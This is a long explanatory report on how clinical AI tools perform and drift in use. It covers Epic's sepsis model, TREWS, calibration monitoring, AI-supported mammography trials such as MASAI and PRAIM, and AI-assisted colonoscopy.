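Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Each hospital can train the model on data from its own past patients. Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ damage. In practice, researchers infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics.

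*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation, covering 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had trained the model locally. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. It kept most of this accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, which they often order when they suspect sepsis.

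The table shows how the second version performed in each system when the threshold was set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. Its last column gives the share of cases that the researchers left out because the patient met the definition within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Patients flagged who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
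|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital can't safely copy another's alert threshold. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many of the patients whom a threshold of 14 catches. The model caught 60% of the sepsis cases counted at Michigan, but about 42% of all cases there if the omitted ones are treated as missed. However, a patient who is septic on arrival would gain little from a prediction.

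Sepsis models also appear more accurate when studies assess them per patient rather than per alert. Many studies judge a patient's whole stay by the highest score, a practice that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises. Staff receive alerts one at a time and need to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduces their number but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

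Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Its AUROC was 0.89. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those had sepsis. No threshold made more than half of the alerts correct. The AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments but 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly every patient has abnormal readings. It also dropped to 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate test, so the model may still rely partly on doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

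Local training may have helped, but neither evaluation can prove it. Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time, and every hospital in both studies used a locally trained version. The best evidence that local training works is that the second version did as well at Mass General Brigham as in Epic's own tests, where the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88, while the first version had done much worse outside Epic's tests than in them. To measure the effect of local training directly, hospitals would have to run the model with and without it on the same patients.

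Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations, with 731 hospitals, used it and that more than 100 organisations still used the first. Replacing the first version would probably improve accuracy more than any amount of monitoring.

### TREWS and the evidence on deaths

Better predictions save lives only if they lead to better treatment. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has some of the strongest reported results. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes it as a model that learns different patterns of sepsis and accounts for other illnesses that resemble it. In 469,419 hospital visits, it raised 31,591 alerts, about one for every 15 visits, and flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of the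 evaluated alerts were for confirmed sepsis. In at least one hospital, TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared, which avoids some false alarms but gives staff less warning.

The main study of how TREWS affects patients, by Roy Adams and colleagues in 2022, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. This was a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% in the first group and 17.6% in the second. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a reduction of 4.5 points among patients whom TREWS also marked as high risk. It adds that several of the researchers had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which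 sells such software.

Every patient in this study had a TREWS alert, and the study compared groups that differed in how quickly someone confirmed it. It did not compare hospitals with TREWS to hospitals without it. Clinicians on a well-staffed ward may confirm alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways, which would exaggerate the benefit. They may also respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would hide some of it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The results are good evidence that patients did better when staff responded promptly, but not good evidence that installing TREWS reduced deaths.

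The commentary on Epic's model calls the TREWS study a "trial", but the study did not randomize patients or hospitals. The commentary attributes much of TREWS' success to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it. This is plausible because staff are more likely to read alerts they find useful. At one health system that used Epic's model, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts in 2023. However, the commentary notes that TREWS and Epic's model also differ in their training data and in how hospitals introduced them.

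Reviews disagree about the effects of sepsis alerts in general. AHRQ found no demonstrated effect on adults' deaths, length of stay or treatment in studies published up to August 2023. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of studies. AHRQ considered only research with a site in the United States, and it gave little weight to 36 studies that compared patients before and after an alert was introduced, without a separate comparison group.

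Before-and-after studies of sepsis alerts can be misleading because the alerts change who receives the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 of them die. After it introduces alerts, doctors also diagnose 50 milder cases a year, and two of those patients die. The death rate drops from 20% to about 15% even if the alerts save nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a 2023 study that credited an alert based on Epic's model with 44% lower odds of death from sepsis.

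Randomised trials avoid the problem, but they are rare. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. About 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with 60% in the usual-care group. This is solid evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, though faster treatment does not guarantee fewer deaths. No comparable trial supports Epic's second version, and neither of its large evaluations measured its effect on deaths.

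### How an unchanged model goes wrong

A sepsis model can become less accurate even if nobody alters its code. The most obvious reason is a change in the kinds of patients a hospital treats, which happened abruptly with COVID-19 and happens on a smaller scale when a hospital opens a cancer ward. Cancer treatment often causes fever and abnormal blood counts, so these are weaker signs of sepsis in cancer patients than in the patients the model was trained on.

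Staff can also change how they order tests or record diagnoses. Suppose doctors order a lactate test mainly when they suspect sepsis, and the model learns to treat the order itself as a warning sign. If the hospital then starts to order the test for every emergency patient, scores will rise for people who are no sicker than before. Changes in how diagnoses are recorded distort the outcome data rather than the model's inputs. If the hospital begins to record sepsis more readily, the model will seem to miss more cases even though the same patients are falling ill.

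The third cause is successful treatment. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early care. If doctors ignore the alerts, 40% prove correct. If doctors treat all 100 patients and prevent 20 of the 40 cases, only 20% of the alerts prove correct, and the model looks half as accurate in the hospital's records.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition depends partly on whether doctors order cultures and antibiotics, which an alert may prompt them to do. Wong and colleagues looked for this bias and found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced the second version. This is only partly reassuring, because all four systems already had alerts from the first version. Extra diagnoses and prevented cases could also have cancelled each other out.

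### Calibration drift

New patients, new habits and successful treatment can all cause calibration drift, even in a model that still ranks patients correctly. In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. The overall odds of sepsis, meaning the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, rise from 1/9 to 1/4. If sepsis looks the same in both hospitals, multiplying each patient's predicted odds by 2.25 corrects the model's estimates.

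| Risk predicted by the model | Actual risk in the second hospital |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 60% |

The model still ranks the patients in the same order, so the AUROC hasn't changed. But if the hospital alerts staff at a predicted risk of 20%, it will now miss patients whose predicted risk is 10% but whose actual risk is 20%. Monitoring the AUROC alone would not reveal this. Epic's scores also aren't probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Hospitals that use them have to work out from their own records what risk each score represents.

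Long-term studies have found this pattern in real data. Guan and colleagues describe research that tested seven models for predicting acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks became less accurate as the frequency of kidney injury and its relation to the inputs changed. Several models of death within 30 days of hospital admission also lost calibration.

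Researchers used 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland from 2016 to 2018 to track four models that predicted, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The models remained effective for more than a year after training and then gradually declined. A study of UK heart surgery from 2012 to 2019 also found strong evidence that five models became less accurate.

The Maryland researchers found that standard testing before release was a poor guide to long-term reliability. Developers often use ten-fold cross-validation. They split old records into ten parts and test the model on each part after training it on the other nine. If they split the records at random, each part contains patients from the same years, so the test doesn't measure how well the model will work on patients from later years.

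The Maryland result comes from predicting death from stored records. No doctor acted on those predictions, as doctors do with a live sepsis alert, so the result does not guarantee that a sepsis model will stay accurate for a year. Dutta and colleagues found no week-to-week drift in Epic's second version, but they followed it for less than six months. At the pace seen in Maryland, a decline would not have begun by then.

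### Monitoring a model in use

The simplest way to monitor a sepsis model is to compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticizes hospitals for often doing this only occasionally and by hand, and proposes formal tests with a known rate of false alarms. A hospital would decide how large a loss of accuracy matters clinically, then test whether the actual loss exceeds it. This avoids alarms over a tiny decline that is statistically significant only because the hospital has many patients.

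Control charts are useful for detecting small but lasting changes. One type, called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total of how far results exceed an acceptable level:

new total = max(0, old total + x − k).

Here x is the latest result and k is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose a group of hospitals has 100 sepsis cases a week and its model normally misses 40. To detect a rise to 45, the group sets k halfway between the two, at 42.5, and investigates when the total exceeds 25. While the model works normally, the total usually stays close to zero. If misses rise to 45 a week, the total grows by 2.5 a week on average and crosses the limit after about ten weeks.

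A simpler chart might raise an alarm only when a single week has 55 or more misses, about three standard deviations above normal. It would take about eight months on average to detect the same change. CUSUM is faster because it combines weak evidence from many weeks. But even with CUSUM, a hospital with ten sepsis cases a week would need about two years, because it collects evidence a tenth as fast.

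All these charts depend on knowing the outcomes, which takes time. Half of the septic patients in the Oregon system stayed more than 11 days, and a quarter stayed about three weeks or more. Deaths within 30 days take at least a month to count. A hospital that analyses admissions too early will leave out many of its most complicated patients and misjudge the model's accuracy.

Hospitals can get an earlier warning by tracking the model's inputs and scores, which doesn't require waiting for patients' outcomes. Statistical tests such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, can show whether this month's scores differ from those of a reference period. A daily count of alerts would have revealed the effect of COVID-19 within weeks. But such tests can't distinguish a faulty model from one that correctly detects sicker patients. They may also miss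 a change in the relation between inputs and sepsis if the inputs look the same.

To find out whether the model is wrong, someone has to check patients' records. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients is inefficient because missed cases are rare. In a hospital where 3% of patients have sepsis and the model catches 60% of them, a reviewer who reads 300 unflagged records would find only about four missed cases. A faster method is to start with unflagged patients who later received antibiotics or moved to intensive care. The reviewer should also sample some of the others and weight the results accordingly, since this shortcut overlooks patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

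The more tests a hospital runs, the more false alarms it can expect. If it checks 100 inputs and patient groups each month, with a 5% false alarm rate for each, it can expect five false alarms a month. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the share of false alarms across all the tests. Checking only the average accuracy would avoid the problem but could hide a decline in one group of patients.

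### When retraining helps and when it harms

The right correction depends on what has changed. If sepsis has only become more common, the hospital can recalibrate the model by multiplying the odds, as in the example of the two hospitals, without changing the rest. This requires fewer cases than retraining, which estimates the whole model again. If the relation between the inputs and sepsis has changed, recalibration may not be enough. If someone has connected a blood test to the wrong field in the record, the hospital should repair the connection, since retraining would only fit the model to the wrong data.

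Retraining on recent data can help. Guan and colleagues describe research in which models trained on old patient records predicted less accurately than models trained on newer ones, because medical practice had changed. Adding out-of-date records therefore does not always improve a model. However, a model that learns mainly from recent patients can lose accuracy on rare illnesses or patient groups it used to handle well, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A hospital that retrained its model at the height of a COVID-19 wave could have had this problem once its usual patients returned.

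Successful treatment makes retraining more dangerous. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 flagged patients would have developed sepsis, but doctors prevented half of the cases. A model retrained on those records would put the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, these patients would no longer trigger alerts. Doctors might then stop treating them early, and the number who develop sepsis could return to 40 in 100. The retrained model would be less safe than the old one even though it fitted the latest data better.

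One solution is to record which patients received early treatment because of an alert, and to account for this when retraining the model. That is difficult, since doctors treat the patients who worry them most. Another is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients and track their outcomes, but few hospitals would accept this once staff rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions of Epic's model without issuing alerts, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

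## Breast cancer screening with AI

Radiologists were using software to help read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) long before hospitals used it to warn of sepsis. The first generation did well in tests but worse than expected in ordinary clinics. The evidence for the current generation is much stronger and includes a large randomised trial, but almost all of it comes from a single round of screening.

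Screening programmes invite healthy women, typically aged 50 to 69, for a mammogram every two or three years. If the images look suspicious, the programme recalls the woman for more tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer that screening finds, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most other countries use two.

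### Computer-aided detection

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system for mammograms in 1998. CAD searched the images for patterns its developers had described in advance, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits, and marked them. The radiologist was supposed to read the mammogram unaided before checking the marks. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to pay extra for CAD, and within about ten years clinics used it for most American screening mammograms.

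In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 43 clinics, seven of which had started to use computer-aided detection (CAD). In those seven, specificity fell from about 90% to 87% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The drop in specificity means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women screened.

Constance Lehman and colleagues published a later study in 2015, using more than 600,000 mammograms from 2003 to 2009, by which time radiologists were used to the software. Sensitivity was 85% with CAD and 87% without it, and specificity was almost the same. Both studies were observational, so the clinics that bought CAD may have differed from the others. But Lehman's team found that radiologists who worked both with and without CAD missed more cancers when they used it.

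Early tests had mostly checked whether CAD marked the cancers on old mammograms, including some that radiologists had missed. They didn't measure how busy radiologists would respond to the marks. Suppose CAD marks 90% of cancers and also makes one false mark per woman. In a test where half the women have cancer, nearly a third of the marks are correct. In a screening programme where five women in 1,000 have cancer, only about one mark in 220 is correct. Radiologists will therefore recall many healthy women if they trust the marks, and will dismiss the few correct marks if they learn to ignore them.

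### What current systems do

Current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes. They score each examination for how suspicious it looks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to use the software where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. It can sort examinations by risk, so that two radiologists read only the riskier ones and one reads the rest. It can replace the second radiologist, with a panel to settle disagreements. Or it can assist the radiologists by marking suspicious areas.

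How radiologists use the software determines who can catch its mistakes. When it only marks suspicious areas, two radiologists may still see a cancer it missed, but when it sorts that cancer into the low-risk group, only one radiologist reads the scan.

Kelly and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, simulated replacing the second reader with Google's system, using mammograms of 115,973 British women from 2015 and 2016. Reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers found rose by about 18%. The software and one radiologist together found 231 cancers that two radiologists had missed, but missed 40 that the two radiologists had found. The results are encouraging, but they come from old records, and a real panel might have overruled the software on some of the 231.

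### Interval cancers

The number of cancers found at screening is an unreliable measure of benefit because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Finding these cancers, which is called overdiagnosis, raises the detection rate but leads to needless surgery and anxiety.

Interval cancers are a better measure. These are cancers diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next scheduled mammogram, often because the woman has noticed a lump. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* puts them at around 30% of cancers in screened women and describes them as aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. Few of them are harmless, so a fall in their number is much stronger evidence that screening has improved.

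Better reading cannot prevent all interval cancers, because some grow after the mammogram and others don't show up on it. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 69% of them. Software may detect some signs that people can't. In the British records, Google's system flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, but it marked the exact spot of the cancer in only 58% of those, or about one interval cancer in seven. A flag in the wrong place might not have led to a diagnosis.

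### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

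The final results appeared in January 2026. The interval cancer results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, and the detection rates come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The position paper also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

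| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided that AI would pass if it raised the interval cancer rate by no more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so it narrowly passed. This is good evidence that the programme could cut the reading workload by almost half without making screening much worse.

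MASAI did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference of 11 is smaller than the standard deviation expected from chance, about 13. By the approximation used for Waymo's crash rates, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of this size.

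The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is less impressive than it looks. The trial calculated sensitivity as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so, apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have been found after the interval between screenings, or never. Sensitivity would have risen to 78% even if AI had prevented no interval cancers.

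The position paper says most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, since screening is meant to find small invasive cancers. But some of these cancers grow slowly, and their size doesn't show which would have become dangerous.

### The German study

MASAI tested one program in one country. PRAIM, a German study, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. It was not randomised, because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI made by the company Vara. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer.

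Vara's software tags the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as normal. It also has a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist marks one of these as unsuspicious, the software shows a warning with the location of the suspected cancer, and the radiologist can change the assessment or reject the warning.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

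These results depend heavily on statistical adjustment. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a gap of only 8%, and the AI group's unadjusted recall rate was higher, at 44.5 compared with 38.4. Some radiologists had used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which moved women with cancer into the control group. The researchers had not foreseen this and had to change their analysis plan.

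Their new method adjusted for which radiologists had read an examination and whether the software had tagged it as normal. It gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. They also tested the method on a comparison where AI could not have made a difference, and found an effect of 0.8%, close to the correct answer of zero. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test can't rule out a bias large enough to account for a good part of the reported increase. Some of the authors worked for Vara.

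More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Only some cases become invasive. The rate of DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. PRAIM's first results do not include data on interval cancers, so they cannot show how much of the increase is overdiagnosis.

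The safety net's warnings led to a cancer diagnosis far more often than CAD's marks had. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings, of which 204, or about one in 11, led to a diagnosis. PRAIM is good evidence that radiologists in many ordinary clinics can use AI to find more cancers without recalling more women. But MASAI is better evidence that the AI itself caused the increase in detection, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

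### When the mammography machine changes

AI for mammography can go wrong even if the software, the radiologists and the population being screened stay the same. The clearest case comes from the Grampian region of Scotland, where researchers ran a commercial program called Mia on the mammograms of 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. They used old records, so the program's errors affected no patients.

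With the manufacturer's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5%. Mia's developers had not tested it on this model of mammography machine, so they used some of the local mammograms to calculate a new threshold. The researchers then noticed that Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the period, on a different date for each of four machines. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software.

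With the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. Nobody had changed Mia, and the radiologists' recall rate stayed about the same. Other explanations are unlikely because the machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at once. The upgrade must have changed the images in a way that people hardly noticed but that raised Mia's scores.

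The remedy was separate thresholds on Mia's scale from 0 to 1, with 0.27 for images from before the upgrade and 0.43 for those from after it. This lowered the overall recall rate to 13%, still well above the 9% that British standards allow when two radiologists read each mammogram. With these thresholds, Mia would have flagged 91% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 86% for the first radiologist.

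The Scottish upgrade produced false alarms, which a programme would notice within weeks. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the software would miss cancers while the recall rate looked excellent. The missed cancers would be discovered only when women fell ill or returned for their next mammogram, up to three years later. Recalibration is also slow. The developers needed 35 additional cancer cases from after the upgrade to set the second threshold reliably. At the Scottish rate of eight cancers per 1,000 women, a service would have to screen over 4,000 women to find that many.

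Google's system had a similar problem when Kelly and colleagues ran it at 12 London screening sites in 2023, without showing its results to the radiologists. They had set the threshold for recall using data from 2016. In the first two weeks or so, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, more than twice the first radiologist's rate in each. Raising the threshold lowered these rates to 6.7% and 10.0%.

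The software still ranked the mammograms as accurately as it had on the old data, so only its scores had shifted, much like the calibration drift of sepsis models. But with a higher threshold, the software also catches fewer cancers. The London sites found only 73 cancers during the test, too few to measure this reduction precisely. Recall rates also varied considerably from week to week, which makes gradual drift hard to spot.

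### Automation bias in radiology

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

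| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. The effect is too large to be explained by chance. Still, an incorrect category does not always mean a missed cancer, and the figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion.

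A newer British experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eye movements of ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median sensitivity for the 14 cancers that the software missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also rested slightly less often on those images with AI. The readers were better with AI than without it at dismissing healthy cases that the software had wrongly marked.

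Whether this bias outweighs the benefits of AI depends on how often the software misses a cancer. If it misses 10% of cancers, and readers catch 39% of those instead of 71%, overall sensitivity falls by 3.2 percentage points. To compensate, the software would have to help readers raise their detection rate for the other 90% by at least 3.6 points. MASAI's higher detection rate suggests that a good system can do this, even when only one radiologist reads most women's mammograms. But the radiologists in these experiments saw far more cancers and software errors than they would in a normal week, so their reactions may differ in practice.

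Researchers can't ethically give radiologists false advice about real patients, so live screening provides only indirect evidence of how much radiologists rely on the software. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net warnings they saw (52%), so they weren't following it blindly, but nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were right.

The greater danger is a "normal" tag on a mammogram that shows a cancer. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this tag (0.13 per 1,000), compared with 25 among 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 15. Automation bias would also produce such a gap, but so would the radiologists' habit of switching viewers. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious in a "normal" examination had reason to open it in other software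 with better tools for comparing images, which could move that cancer into the control group. Radiologists in both groups referred about 5% of these examinations for discussion with colleagues, which suggests that the tag did not make them much less careful.

### Successive screening rounds

None of this evidence shows whether AI-supported screening gets better or worse over the years. Searches found no published series that follows the same programme's detection, recall and interval cancer rates over several rounds with AI. The gap extends beyond mammography. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for monitoring after release.

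Copenhagen's breast cancer screening programme, which invites women every two years, introduced AI in November 2021. The University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* compares the year before with the first 11 months after. Radiologists found more cancers with AI, and the positive predictive value rose from 22.5% to 33.5%. However, a single before-and-after comparison cannot show a trend, and the programme changed its rules during those 11 months. According to *Early indicators of the impact of using AI in mammography screening*, only one radiologist read examinations with AI scores of up to 5 at first, and up to 7 from May 2022.

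MASAI gives a rough indication of how detection changed within one screening round. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without among the first 80,033 women. Subtracting these women from the final totals leaves rates of about 7.3 and 4.6 for the remaining 26,000 or so. The advantage of AI seems to have grown as radiologists gained experience with it, but chance could easily explain the change because the later rates are based on only about 94 and 59 cancers.

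A software update can improve the recognition of cancers that radiologists already find without improving the recognition of interval cancers, which they missed at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one on past mammograms. The later version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM, and the study's main results combine all the versions.

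A second round of screening with AI would also help to show whether the additional cancers in MASAI were mostly dangerous cancers found early or overdiagnosed ones. If most were dangerous cancers found early, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening than women in the control group. If most were overdiagnosed, the two groups should have about the same number. A programme that has recently introduced AI should therefore expect its detection rate to fall in the second round if the software is working well. But the rate could also fall because the software has deteriorated or radiologists have become complacent, and the programme could tell these explanations apart only by checking its interval cancer rate.

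## Colonoscopy with AI and the skill of the doctor

A doctor performing a colonoscopy, called an endoscopist, has to produce the images as well as interpret them, unlike a radiologist reading a finished mammogram. The endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws the camera while inspecting the lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer over the years, and removes any found. AI can now help find adenomas, and researchers have studied whether endoscopists who get used to this help become worse at working without it.

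### What the software does

Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. An adenoma is one kind of polyp, which is any growth on the bowel lining. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it can't detect a polyp behind a fold unless the doctor exposes it.

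The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate (ADR):

ADR = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma / all colonoscopies.

Patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctor has a high adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds one adenoma and overlooks four gets the same credit as one who finds all five, but the ADR is still a fairly good measure because careful doctors are more likely to find at least one. AI could weaken the link between a high ADR and careful searching. Henry and East (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the software helps doctors detect small adenomas that are already in view, which raises the ADR even if they search no more thoroughly.

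### Whether the extra finds matter

AI raises the adenoma detection rate in most trials. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials that found an average increase of 8.1 percentage points. Some later trials found no significant gain, including one in German private practices described in ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026).

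The largest test in ordinary practice comes from American veterans' hospitals. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) describes a trial that gave AI devices to randomly selected hospitals. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without them. The net gain was therefore about 4.9 percentage points.

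Most of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are tiny. In the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, doctors found similar numbers of advanced adenomas with and without AI. Advanced adenomas are the large or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer. Doctors also remove more harmless growths when they use AI. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports a 39% increase in the removal of hyperplastic polyps. These extra removals add cost and anxiety without preventing cancer.

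Henry and East suspect that the boxes may even distract doctors from dangerous growths. They cite a study by Okumura and colleagues (2025). *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* compared 2,356 AI-assisted colonoscopies at a Japanese centre with 2,356 similar ones done without AI. The published rate of invasive cancer was 0.7% with AI and 1.8% without. Okumura's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) gives the counts as 16 and 31. But 31 cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3%, so the published percentages appear to be shares of the growths that doctors found. AI lowers such a share simply by adding small growths to the total.

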